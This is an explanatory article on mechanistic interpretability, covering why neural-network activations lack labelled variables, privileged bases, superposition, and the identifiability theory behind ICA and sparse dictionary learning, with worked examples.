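# Statistical Signatures That Distinguish a Neural Network's Natural Variables from Arbitrary Projections

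## Why a network's activations do not come with labelled variables

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program does some task well. The network processes its input in layers. A layer typically multiplies a list of numbers from the previous layer by a matrix of weights, then applies a simple nonlinear function to produce a new list. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces one such list, or vector, at each layer for each token. This vector is called an activation.

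Activations carry what the network has computed about its input so far, but without labels. A programmer who stores a customer's age in a variable can name it "age", but training does not name the quantities a network computes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks compute their outputs, have to find these variables afterwards, and an activation vector can be split into components in infinitely many ways. To choose among the splits, they look for statistical signatures, such as sparsity or independence, that they expect the network's natural variables to show and arbitrary components to lack. A natural variable is a quantity that organises the network's own computation, as opposed to a direction an analyst could have picked at random. A feature is a candidate natural variable, usually a direction or small subspace identified by a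 decomposition method.

### Directions and the change of basis

Suppose a layer has only two hidden units, and its activation for some token is h = (3, 1). A direction is a vector of length one, and the projection of h onto it is the dot product of the two. Along (1, 0) the projection is 3, the first unit's value. Along (0.6, 0.8) it is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Either number could be the value of a variable the network represents, and we can't tell which from the arithmetic alone.

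Suppose a unit in the next layer reads h with weights W = (2, 1), so that it receives 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. If we relabel the plane with a matrix R that turns (a, b) into (a + b, a − b), the activation becomes Rh = (4, 2). If we also change the unit's weights to WR⁻¹ = (1.5, 0.5), it still receives 1.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 7. This works for every input and every invertible R, because (WR⁻¹)(Rh) = Wh, so linear readout alone favours no axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point with word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words at a language model's input. Applying a random linear transformation to the embeddings and its inverse to the weights that follow produces an identical model with completely different axes.

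Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, contain a large space of roughly this sort. Each layer adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, and later layers read from it through weight matrices. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tried the relabelling on a transformer whose normalisation step commutes with rotations, multiplying every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream by a random rotation or its inverse. The test loss was about 3.02 and changed far less than it does between training runs with different random seeds.

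Separate training runs seem to naturally produce different coordinate systems. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small open language model, trained from different seeds. A decomposition fitted to one copy's activations reconstructed another copy's activations less accurately than a constant guess would have. Fitting one rotation for each pair of copies recovered almost all of the lost accuracy. McCann concludes that the rotations are uniformly random, but part of the evidence is weaker than it looks. The fitted matrices are as far from the identity matrix as random rotations should be, but so would be almost any reordering of the axes. Either way, knowing what coordinate 17 does in one copy doesn't help identify what coordinate 17 does in another.

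### What can break the tie

The most obvious reason that relabelling can change a network's behaviour is a nonlinear function that acts on each unit separately. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero. It turns the activation (3, −1) into (3, 0), which R then turns into (3, 3). If R is applied first, the activation becomes (2, 4), which ReLU leaves unchanged. The nonlinearity acts along the axes of the individual hidden units, which form the neuron basis. Researchers call this basis privileged because the architecture singles it out. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal found that arbitrary rotations of a real network's representations cannot be inverted, whereas those of a linear network can.

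A network's variables need not line up with a privileged basis. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested whether they tend to. Bird designed activation functions that act along axes other than the standard ones, trained small image autoencoders (networks that compress a picture and rebuild it), and measured the share of activations inside a narrow cone as it swept through different directions. After training, the activations clustered along the activation function's axes, or opposite them, and not along the standard axes. Untrained networks showed no such pattern. This is good evidence that the activation function causes the alignment, at least in small networks. It is weaker evidence about why activations gather into discrete groups, because, as *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) points out, the experiment included no activation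 function that treats all directions alike.

The training algorithm can also favour particular axes. In a 200-million-parameter model, Elhage and colleagues found that 20 to 60 of the residual stream's 1,280 coordinates took extreme values in a typical layer, even though no elementwise function acts on the stream and its coordinates should therefore be arbitrary. Changing the normalisation step did not remove the extreme values. The researchers then trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers. It performed just as well, but the extreme values appeared in the coordinates where the layers compute instead of in the stream. The researchers tentatively attributed them to Adam, a standard training algorithm that scales the step for each weight by the history of that weight's own gradients.

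*Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* describes the difference with a thought experiment in which one rotates a network's parameters, trains it, and rotates them back. Plain gradient descent returns the same model as it would have without the rotation, but Adam returns a different one. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, ran a similar experiment on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. A head's scores depend on two weight matrices only through their product, so both can be rotated without changing the function. Singh trained pairs of transformers that differed only by such rotations. Each pair stayed together under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam, and by the end of training their products were 56% apart. This shows that Adam is sensitive to axes, but Singh did not test whether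 it produced the extreme coordinates in the residual stream.

The data can also reveal the directions that store a network's variables, depending on how those variables are distributed. Suppose two variables are zero most of the time, and each is stored along its own direction in the plane. Most activations fall on one of two lines, so a scatter plot shows a cross whose arms point along the two directions. If the variables are Gaussian instead, with equal spread and perpendicular directions, the plot is a round blob. Any pair of perpendicular axes fits the blob equally well, so no amount of data can identify the original directions.

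Finally, later layers use some quantities and not others. In the worked example, the relabelling changed the activation from (3, 1) to (4, 2) but left the next unit's input at 7. The quantities that later layers use have the same value in every coordinate system. But recorded activations alone may not be enough to find them, so an analyst needs the weights or an experiment on the running network.

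### Superposition and the main decomposition methods

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the oldest of the common methods. It finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on for the remaining dimensions. It uses only variances and correlations. Whitening the data rescales it linearly so that every direction has unit variance and no two perpendicular directions are correlated. After whitening, PCA can no longer distinguish one direction from another.

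Independent component analysis (ICA) usually starts from that point. It searches for directions whose projections are statistically independent, in practice by making the projections as non-Gaussian as possible. It can find non-Gaussian projections in the cross-shaped example but not in the blob. Like PCA, standard ICA returns at most as many components as the space has dimensions.

That limit matters if networks use superposition, which means storing more features than they have dimensions, along directions that are not orthogonal. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in a toy network that compresses a list of features x into a shorter vector h = Wx and reconstructs the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). In one example, the network had two dimensions for five features of unequal importance. When all five features were usually present, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped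 the rest. When features were mostly zero, it stored additional ones and accepted some interference between them, which causes little error if two features rarely appear together. A version without the ReLU kept only the most important features however sparse the data were. Superposition in this network therefore required both sparse data and a nonlinearity to remove small errors.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, emphasises that superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models. The usual evidence for it is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. But neurons can do this even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own, and a simple rotation of the features away from the neuron basis would also produce mixed responses.

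The sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes superposition as its starting point. It is a small network trained to rebuild activations from a dictionary, a set of directions called atoms, which is usually several times larger than the number of dimensions. The encoder turns an activation into a code, a list with one coefficient per atom:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b)

The decoder adds up the atoms in those proportions to get a reconstruction, ĥ = Dz, where each column of D is an atom. Training minimises

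‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (a penalty on the active coefficients in z)

averaged over many activations. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards using few atoms at once, with λ setting the exchange rate. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, write the penalty as a count of the nonzero coefficients. A count is awkward to optimise, so in practice researchers substitute something smoother, often the sum of the coefficients' sizes.

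If h = Dz, then Rh = (RD)z, so a change of basis R changes the atoms but leaves the code z the same. Sparsity or independence in z therefore survives the change of basis, which is not true of any single coordinate of h. The training objective is not always preserved, because a rotation leaves squared error unchanged but a matrix that stretches some directions does not. There is also no guarantee that only one sparse code exists. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) treats SAE features as underdetermined for this reason, and the analyst also chooses λ and the size of the dictionary.

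### Five signatures

A sparse variable is zero, or close to it, on most inputs. Any given sentence covers only a few of the topics a text could be about, so a variable for legal citations should usually be near zero, while a random direction responds slightly to many different topics.

Two variables are independent if the value of one gives no information about the other. Separate facts about the world often vary independently, whereas two arbitrary projections mix some of the same underlying variables. Adding many independent variables together also pushes a projection towards a Gaussian distribution, so heavy tails hint that a direction is less of a mixture.

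A variable with a few possible values, such as the language of a document, might produce clusters of activations with gaps between them. An arbitrary projection tends to make these clusters overlap.

Other variables change smoothly and trace a curve or a surface in activation space. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, which can be far lower than the dimension of the whole space. Engels and colleagues found the days of the week arranged in a circle inside two language models. A circle spans two directions, so a method that looks only for single directions would split it into pieces.

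Unlike the other signatures, causal modularity concerns what the network does. If a computation has separate parts, changing or removing one should disturb only the behaviour that depends on it, and few parts should matter on any one input.

### Three things "natural" can mean

The vocabulary here is ambiguous, including the terms "feature" and "natural". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that "feature" sometimes means a piece of the network, such as a direction, and sometimes a property of the input, such as positive sentiment.

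A variable can mean a true cause of the data. For a language model trained on weather reports, the outside temperature is one such cause because it helped determine what was in the reports, whether or not the model ever represents it. Causal representation learning, a branch of machine learning, studies when one can recover such hidden causes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes the field's central question as identifiability, the property that the data and stated assumptions allow only one answer up to well-understood changes. Observations are sometimes enough, but other cases require extra information, such as the order of events in time or data from several environments.

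It can also mean a regularity in the activations. If each weather station uses its own template, the model's activations may cluster by station. These clusters are real, and any competent method will find them, even if nothing downstream uses them.

It can also mean a variable the network computes with. To choose between "rain" and "snow", the model might use a quantity like "cold enough for snow", which is neither the temperature nor a template. A commenter on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay about methods that study activations in isolation, gives an example of how this meaning differs from the previous one. Suppose the data lie on a complicated curve in two dimensions, and a layer just rotates the plane. A dictionary will divide the curve into pieces both before and after the rotation, although the layer's computation has nothing to do with the curve.

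Evidence about one meaning does not necessarily apply to the others. Identifiability theorems mostly concern hidden causes, under assumptions about how those causes mix. Histograms and cluster counts describe activations. Interventions (deliberate changes to an internal quantity) and analyses of the weights give more direct evidence of what the network uses in its computation. Activation statistics may miss this entirely.

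### Is there a complete list to find?

All this assumes that there are variables to find. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak claim, that networks represent some concepts as directions, from a strong one, that directions are the best representation of every concept. The weak claim has plenty of support, since researchers can often detect a concept using a single direction and often change a model's behaviour by adding that direction to its activations.

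The strong feature hypothesis goes further, holding that a long enough catalogue of features, each with a clear meaning, would describe everything the network computes. Elhage and colleagues lean towards this view. They suggest that a trained network noisily simulates a much larger, sparser one, and they define a feature as something a sufficiently large model would represent with a dedicated neuron, though they treat this as a working definition and do not insist on it.

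There are decent reasons to doubt the hypothesis. A system can act on knowledge without storing it as a variable. For example, a route planner that tries thousands of routes and keeps the shortest can select a bridge over a tunnel, though none of its variables represents why the bridge is better. Barez and colleagues report a related argument that some of a network's features may be by-products of its underlying circuits rather than explicit objects.

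Different parts of a network may also use the same activation in different ways. Suppose a model stores a thousand cities in fifty dimensions that correspond to attributes such as population and distance from the sea. Some later weights respond to Lisbon specifically, while others respond to any coastal city. One can write the activation as a sum over cities or over attributes. Adding the two sums counts everything twice, but keeping only one makes the computation that uses the other look needlessly complicated. Both sets of variables are natural in the sense that the network uses them, but no single dictionary has both as its coefficients.

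It is also unclear how many features a catalogue should list. It might include one feature for dogs, a separate feature for each breed, or both. A dictionary with an atom for every activation in the dataset would reconstruct each one perfectly using a single atom, but would explain nothing about the computation.

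## Theory: what statistical independence can identify

Independence has the oldest and most complete theory of the five signatures. When hidden variables are independent and are mixed linearly, the mixtures alone can be enough to recover them, provided the variables are not Gaussian. The practical test for a single direction is how far the projections onto it depart from a Gaussian distribution. This test is informative because projections onto arbitrary directions are usually close to Gaussian.

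### Most directions look Gaussian

Projecting a large cloud of points in hundreds of dimensions onto a random direction usually produces a histogram that resembles a bell curve, even if the cloud has corners or gaps. Diaconis and Freedman (1984) proved in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit* that most projections behave this way under suitable conditions. Dümbgen and Zerial (2011) later proved in *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* that these conditions are also necessary.

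Suppose the space has q dimensions, and we scale the points so that their average squared length is q. One condition is that nearly all the points have squared length close to q. The other is that two points drawn independently are nearly perpendicular, meaning their dot product is small compared with q.

A random direction can be treated as a list of q independent Gaussian numbers, divided by √q so that its length is about one. The projection of any fixed point is a weighted sum of those numbers, so it is also Gaussian, and its variance is the point's squared length divided by q. If all the points have similar lengths, close to √q, this variance is about 1 for each of them. If they are also nearly perpendicular, their projections are almost independent. The histogram for one direction then looks like a large sample from a single bell curve, whatever the shape of the original cloud. The original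 theorem concerns the limit as q grows, but *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) gives versions for a fixed number of points and dimensions.

Activations from a trained network may break both conditions. Points are not nearly perpendicular if their mean is far from the origin, or if a few coordinates carry much of the variance, as the extreme coordinates of the residual stream may do. Subtracting the mean and whitening corrects both problems. Unequal lengths are a bigger problem. Dümbgen and Zerial show that they make a random projection follow a mixture of Gaussians with different widths, which has heavier tails than a single Gaussian.

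The usual measure of heavy tails is excess kurtosis. For a variable y with mean zero and unit variance, it is the average of y⁴, minus 3, which is zero for a Gaussian. Suppose a cloud of points is Gaussian except that 1% of the points have been made ten times as long. A random direction then has an excess kurtosis of about 74, although no direction is special. Language models produce unusually long activations at some tokens. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026), which applies ICA to such models, rescales every activation to length one before doing anything else. This helps, though whitening afterwards can make the lengths unequal again.

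### Whitening leaves a rotation to find

Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, introduce the method with two people talking in a room and two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, with weights that depend on the distances. The task is to recover the voices from the recordings without knowing the weights. In symbols,

x = As

where x is the list of recordings, s is the list of hidden sources and A is the unknown mixing matrix. If x is an activation, the sources are candidate natural variables and the columns of A are their directions. The mixing has to be linear, since independence alone is not enough when it is not.

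Some ambiguity is unavoidable. Doubling a source and halving its column of A leaves x the same, as does flipping both signs or reordering the sources and their columns together. We can therefore assume that every source has mean zero and unit variance, and try to identify A only up to the order and signs of its columns.

Correlations only partly determine the mixing matrix A. With independent unit-variance sources, the covariance matrix of x is AAᵀ. Hyvärinen and Oja use the example of a mixing matrix with rows (2, 3) and (2, 1), which gives the two recordings variances of 13 and 5 and a covariance of 7. Multiplying this matrix by a 45° rotation gives a different one, with rows (5, 1)/√2 and (3, −1)/√2, but the same variances and covariance. Any other rotation would also leave them unchanged.

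Whitening uses up the information in the covariance matrix. The whitened data are z = Qs, where Q is orthogonal (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection). In 768 dimensions, the width of several small language models, A has 589,824 unknown entries. The covariance matrix supplies 295,296 constraints, about half the number needed, and leaves 294,528 angles undetermined. *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) presented ICA as an extension of PCA to statistics beyond correlations.

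### Non-Gaussianity fixes the rotation

Any projection of the whitened data onto a unit direction is a weighted sum of the sources, y = a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ, whose squared weights add up to 1. Each weight is the cosine of the angle between the projection direction and the direction of that source. Since mixing pushes a projection towards a Gaussian, we should expect the least Gaussian projections where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

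Kurtosis makes this exact. Hyvärinen and Oja give two rules: the excess kurtosis of a sum of independent variables is the sum of theirs, and multiplying a variable by a multiplies its unnormalised kurtosis by a⁴. If source i has excess kurtosis κᵢ, it follows that

excess kurtosis of y = a₁⁴κ₁ + a₂⁴κ₂ + … + aₙ⁴κₙ

The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak, heavy tails and an excess kurtosis of 3. If two sources both have this distribution, the projection along either source's direction also has an excess kurtosis of 3. At 30° from one source, the projection weights the two sources by 0.866 and 0.5. The fourth powers of these weights sum to 0.625, so the excess kurtosis is 3 × 0.625 = 1.875. At 45° it falls to 1.5. An algorithm that rotates a direction until the kurtosis stops rising will therefore stop at a source. It can then search for the next source among the directions perpendicular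 to the first.

The contrast is much greater in high dimensions. For a random direction in n dimensions, the average of aᵢ⁴ is 3/(n(n + 2)), so a random projection of n sources with equal excess kurtosis κ has an average excess kurtosis of 3κ/(n + 2). The table shows this for 768 Laplace sources and for 768 on/off variables that are each on 1% of the time and have an excess kurtosis of about 95.

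| Direction | Laplace sources | Sources on 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One source | 3 | 95 |
| Equal mixture of two | 1.5 | 47.5 |
| Equal mixture of ten | 0.3 | 9.5 |
| Random direction (average) | 0.012 | 0.37 |

A sparse variable has much higher kurtosis than random directions do, but so do mixtures of a few sparse variables. A direction 60° away from a variable that is on 1% of the time has an excess kurtosis of about 6, twice that of a Laplace source. High kurtosis is therefore good evidence that a direction is related to something sparse, but weak evidence that it is the variable's own direction. A local maximum of kurtosis is better evidence, at least if the sources are independent.

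Random directions are also too easy a comparison for a direction found by search. Suppose we draw a million points from a 768-dimensional Gaussian, which has no special directions, and pick the direction toward one of them. That point's projection is about 28, while the others mostly lie between −3 and 3. This point alone raises the sample's excess kurtosis to about 0.6, some fifty times the average for a random mixture of Laplace sources. With only 10,000 points, the excess kurtosis reaches about 50. A fairer baseline for ICA would come from running the same search on Gaussian data with the same number of points.

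Light-tailed sources have negative excess kurtosis (−1.2 for a uniform distribution), so in general one maximises its absolute value. But a few non-Gaussian distributions have an excess kurtosis of exactly zero, and the fourth power makes kurtosis very sensitive to outliers. Liu and Han instead use the logarithm of the hyperbolic cosine, which grows much more slowly than the fourth power.

### Comon's theorem

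Comon proved a general guarantee that does not depend on any particular measure. Suppose there are as many sources as dimensions, A is invertible, and the sources are independent and not constant. Then the distribution of x determines A, up to the order, sign and scale of its columns, if and only if at most one source is Gaussian. Inverting A then gives the sources.

The proof rests on a result that Darmois and Skitovich published separately in 1953. If two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that appears in both sums must be Gaussian or constant. For example, the sum and difference of two independent variables that are uniform between −1 and 1 are uncorrelated but not independent, because if the sum is 2, both variables must be 1 and the difference must be 0. If the two variables are instead Gaussian with equal variance, their sum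 and difference are independent.

Pavan and Miranda (2018), in *On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation*, trace this to an algebraic property of the Gaussian. Let ψ be the logarithm of a distribution's characteristic function, a kind of Fourier transform. The sum and difference can be independent only if ψ(u + v) + ψ(u − v) is a function of u plus a function of v. A standard Gaussian has ψ(t) = −t²/2, so the products of u and v cancel and leave −u² − v². If ψ contained a t⁴ term, a multiple of u²v² would remain. The theorem also rules out every other non-Gaussian distribution.

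To prove Comon's result, suppose y is a second set of independent components. After rescaling to unit variance, y = Ms for some orthogonal matrix M. If M does more than reorder the sources and flip their signs, at least two of its columns contain two or more nonzero entries. The source corresponding to each of these columns appears in at least two independent sums, so it must be Gaussian. Mixing therefore requires at least two Gaussian sources, and is impossible when there is at most one.

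With two or more Gaussian sources, the method can't determine their individual directions, because together they form a round blob whose coordinates are independent after every rotation. The non-Gaussian sources are unaffected. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, cite a theorem under which the columns for these sources remain unique however many Gaussian ones there are. If a 768-dimensional activation contained 68 non-Gaussian sources and 700 Gaussian ones, the data would still determine the 68 non-Gaussian directions, and the Gaussian sources would form a subspace without preferred axes.

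The theorem assumes that the model is true, but ICA returns components even when the model is false, so checking them for independence is essential. Pavan and Miranda show that checking the components in pairs is enough if the sources satisfy Comon's conditions. This makes the test much more practical, since nobody can estimate the joint distribution of hundreds of variables from a realistic sample.

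### More sources than dimensions

Under superposition, A has more columns than rows, so it has no inverse. *Identifiability, separability, and uniqueness of linear ICA models* (Eriksson and Koivunen, 2004) treats finding the mixing matrix and separating the sources as distinct problems with different conditions. The mixing matrix can have a unique solution even when the sources do not. If the sources are independent and none is Gaussian, the distribution of x determines A as long as no two columns lie along the same line.

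Knowing A is not enough to recover the sources. Suppose three sources have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) in the plane. The activation (1, 1) could come from the third source being 1 and the others 0, or from the first two being 1 and the third 0. No linear readout can distinguish these two cases. In dictionary terms, independence can identify the atoms but not the code for a given activation, and choosing a code requires a further assumption such as sparsity.

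Even finding the atoms can be harder than the theorem suggests, because the theorem assumes that we know the whole distribution of x. Suppose three Laplace sources lie in a plane at 0°, 60° and 120°. Their directions are identifiable, but every projection has an excess kurtosis of exactly 1.5, including the projections onto the sources' own directions, so an algorithm that maximises kurtosis cannot find them. Sixth-order statistics vary with direction, but they are harder to estimate from data.

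A Gaussian source also causes more ambiguity here than in the square case. Wang and Seigal take the three directions above, make the third source Gaussian, and construct data with the same distribution from the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 2). They do this by moving some of the Gaussian variation from one source to another, which is possible because sums of Gaussians are Gaussian. They also show that almost all mixing matrices avoid this ambiguity if the number of sources is at most I(I − 1)/2, where I is the number of dimensions. For 768 dimensions the limit is 294,528, or more than 380 sources per dimension, so one Gaussian source is unlikely to be the main obstacle in practice.

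### Dependent sources

Independence is a strong assumption for the variables in a language model. For example, a variable for legal citations and one for formal prose will tend to be active together. If their correlation is 0.5, the directions that read them out of the whitened data are 60° apart. Standard ICA returns perpendicular directions, so at least one of them must be off by 15° or more, no matter how much data is used.

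Other kinds of dependence are less harmful. Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025), in *Beyond independent component analysis*, replace independence with pairwise mean independence, under which knowing one source does not change the expected value of any other. Two sources can then be large on the same inputs, as long as the size of one does not help predict the sign of the other. They prove that A is still identifiable for sufficiently general sources of this kind, and that the assumption cannot be weakened much. If it fails in one direction for even one pair, cumulants (the family of statistics that includes excess kurtosis) of any single order above two no longer determine A in general. In their simulations, enforcing full independence could make the estimates worse when the sources were only mean independent.

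"Sufficiently general" excludes some simple cases. A uniform distribution on a square has independent coordinates. Rotating the square by 45° makes them dependent, because a large value of one restricts the range of the other. But that range stays centred on zero, so they are still mean independent. Full independence therefore identifies only the directions of the sides, while mean independence also allows the diagonals. For an algorithm that uses only fourth-order statistics, Ribot and colleagues' guarantee requires every source to have a different kurtosis. Assuming only mean independence also helps little with variables that are either on or off. Such a variable's expected value is the probability that it is on, so if knowing a second variable does not change that expectation, the two are independent.

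Independent subspace analysis divides the sources into groups and assumes independence between groups but not within them. *Uniqueness of complex and multidimensional independent component analysis* (Theis, 2004) uses a version of the Darmois–Skitovich theorem for vectors to prove a uniqueness result for this model. The result identifies the subspaces but leaves the axes within each one arbitrary. It requires that no group can be split into smaller independent groups, since otherwise merging any two groups would give another valid answer.

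The circle of weekdays that Engels and colleagues found in language models shows why this can be the better description. Suppose the seven days are equally common and evenly spaced around the circle. The two coordinates are uncorrelated but dependent, because their squares always add up to the same number. Every direction in the plane has an excess kurtosis of −1.5, so kurtosis can't be used to choose between pairs of axes. Subspace analysis would keep the plane whole. Engels and colleagues use a separability index to test whether rotating the axes of a plane like this would make its coordinates independent.

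## Theory: when a sparse description is the only one

Under superposition, independence can identify a dictionary's atoms but not the code for a particular activation. Sparsity can sometimes identify both. If an activation is a sum of a few atoms, there may be only one way to write it with so few. This uniqueness depends on the geometry of the atoms and, when the dictionary is unknown, on which atoms appear together in the data.

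### Sparse coding with a known dictionary

Suppose we know the dictionary D, and it has more atoms than the space has dimensions. The equation h = Dz then has infinitely many solutions for the code z. Sparse coding picks the one with the fewest nonzero coefficients. A code is k-sparse if it has at most k nonzero coefficients.

*From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) gives a condition under which this choice is unique. The condition uses the spark of a dictionary, which is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent (meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others). If the spark is greater than 2k, no activation has two different k-sparse codes. Suppose z and z′ were two different k-sparse codes for h. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero coefficients, so some set of 2k or fewer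 atoms would be linearly dependent, which is impossible when the spark is greater than 2k.

For example, take three unit atoms in the plane at 0°, 60° and 120°:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.5, 0.866), d₃ = (−0.5, 0.866)

Any two of these are linearly independent, but d₂ = d₁ + d₃, so the spark is 3. Since 3 is greater than 2, no activation has two different one-atom codes. But 3 is less than 4, so some two-atom codes are ambiguous. For example, adding d₁ to both sides of d₂ = d₁ + d₃ gives d₁ + d₂ = 2d₁ + d₃, so the activation (1.5, 0.866) could mean that the first two variables are both 1, or that the first is 2 and the third is 1.

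An SAE that penalises the sum of the coefficients would choose d₁ + d₂, whose coefficients add up to 2, over 2d₁ + d₃, whose coefficients add up to 3. It would do so even if 2d₁ + d₃ were the true code, because the two codes fit the data equally well and differ only in their penalty.

This kind of exact coincidence is rare in high dimensions. Bruckstein and colleagues note that a dictionary with random Gaussian entries has the largest possible spark, one more than the number of dimensions. In 768 dimensions the spark would be 769, so codes with up to 384 active atoms would be unique however many atoms the dictionary had. But trained dictionaries are not random, and computing their spark requires a search through subsets of atoms.

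Mutual coherence is much easier to compute. It is the largest absolute cosine between any two different atoms, written μ. *Compressed Sensing for Wireless Communications* (2015) gives the bound

spark ≥ 1 + 1/μ

In the three-atom example μ is 0.5, so the bound gives exactly 3. The bound is usually far too cautious. Among 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions, the closest pair has a cosine of about 0.19, which guarantees uniqueness only for codes of up to about three atoms. The best possible arrangement of that many atoms would still have a coherence of at least 0.033, which would guarantee uniqueness only up to 15 atoms.

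Spark also ignores near misses. Two atoms 1° apart are independent, but they differ by a vector of length 0.017, so a reconstruction error of that size can hide which one was active. The restricted isometry property deals with this. A dictionary has the property at level δ, for sets of a given size, if

(1 − δ)‖c‖² ≤ ‖D_S c‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖c‖²

for every set S of that many atoms and every list of coefficients c. In other words, no combination of the atoms is much shorter or longer than its coefficients suggest. For perpendicular atoms δ is 0. In the three-atom example it is 0.5 for pairs and 1 for all three, since d₁ − d₂ + d₃ has length zero.

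Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, prove that k-sparse codes are unique if δ is below 1 for sets of 2k atoms. The inequality also implies that if two k-sparse codes both reconstruct an activation to within ε, the distance between them is at most 2ε/√(1 − δ).

A unique code can still be hard to find, because searching for the sparsest code is NP-hard in general. Minimising the sum of the absolute coefficients is much easier, and Candes and Tao prove that it finds the right code under a condition roughly three times as strict as the one for uniqueness. For random dictionaries with twice as many atoms as dimensions, their proof covers codes that use at most one atom in about 4,300. In their experiments, the method worked with up to about 17% of the atoms active. A dictionary that fails one of these conditions may therefore still have recoverable codes.

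### Learning the dictionary from data

Sparse data can determine an unknown dictionary, but only if the atoms appear in varied enough combinations. Suppose every code has two active atoms, and d₁ appears only with d₂. The activations containing d₁ then fill a plane, and any two independent vectors in that plane would describe those activations equally well. If d₁ also appears with d₃, those activations fill a second plane, which meets the first along the line through d₁.

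In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) turn this idea into a general proof. Each set of k atoms spans a k-dimensional subspace. With enough samples from that subspace, any other dictionary that fits the data with k-sparse codes must contain k atoms that span the same subspace. Intersecting these subspaces eventually leaves only the lines through individual atoms.

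Their theorem assumes that the dictionary has a spark greater than 2k and that there are k + 1 random samples from every possible set of k atoms. The dictionary and all the codes are then unique with probability one, up to order and scale. The extra sample is needed because any k vectors lie in some k-dimensional subspace, so only a larger group can give evidence that its members share the same atoms. A stronger version gives a fixed list of codes that works for every dictionary with a large enough spark, but it requires more samples. Neither version guarantees that a training algorithm will find the solution.

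No dataset comes close to meeting this requirement. With 4,096 atoms and k = 40, typical numbers for a small SAE, there are about 10⁹⁶ sets of active atoms. Hillar and Sommer expect that far fewer samples are enough, and they describe a supporting experiment in which researchers compressed small patches of natural images with a random matrix and learned a sparse dictionary for the result. The atoms looked like noise, but correlating their coefficients with the original patches recovered the edge-like patterns that sparse coding finds in uncompressed images. An atom that looks like noise can therefore still have a meaningful coefficient.

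*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that the data need not contain every combination of atoms. A suitably balanced collection of sets of atoms is enough if the sets containing any given atom have only that atom in common. For instance, we could arrange 4,096 atoms in a 64 × 64 grid and let each row and each column be a set. Each atom's row and column share no other atom, so these 128 sets are enough. The proof still requires an enormous number of samples from each set.

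Their result also holds despite small errors and a dictionary that is somewhat too large. In the grid example, a learned dictionary with 100 extra atoms would still contain close copies of at least 3,996 of the original ones. The result can hold even when the spark condition fails. They take five perpendicular atoms, e₁ to e₅, and add a sixth, v = e₁ + e₃ + e₅. Some two-atom codes are then ambiguous, since v − e₅ = e₁ + e₃, but suitable data are still enough to identify all six atoms.

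Far fewer samples are enough when there are only as many atoms as dimensions. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, assume that each coefficient is independently nonzero with the same small probability. They prove that a number of samples proportional to n log n, where n is the number of dimensions, determines the dictionary with high probability. When each activation uses only a few atoms, no method could succeed with substantially fewer samples, because every atom has to appear at least once.

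The proof is about projections, because with a square dictionary each coefficient is a projection of the activation, up to scale. If two coefficients are each nonzero on 1% of activations, a mixture of them is nonzero on almost 2%, so the projections that are zero most often are the original variables. This supports using sparsity as a signature, but the result does not extend to superposition, where there may be no projection that isolates a single variable.

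Spielman and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm, but it needs more data, on the order of n² log² n samples. It works when each activation uses at most about √n atoms, which is about 28 in 768 dimensions, ignoring constant factors. Somewhat above that level, algorithms of this type fail with high probability, even though the solution is still unique.

### What it means for an SAE to be identifiable

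These theorems apply most directly to TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest coefficients and set the rest to zero. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that two TopK SAEs trained on the same data must learn the same dictionary if they reconstruct the data perfectly, the data are varied enough, and the encoder recovers every k-sparse code from its decoded activation. Under the last condition, two different k-sparse codes can't produce the same activation, so the spark is greater than 2k.

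The argument is valid, but real SAEs do not reconstruct activations perfectly. Song and colleagues say that training encourages the round-trip property. However, the loss measures errors in activations, not in codes, so it is hard to see why minimising it would ensure a correct round trip for combinations of atoms that never occur in the data.

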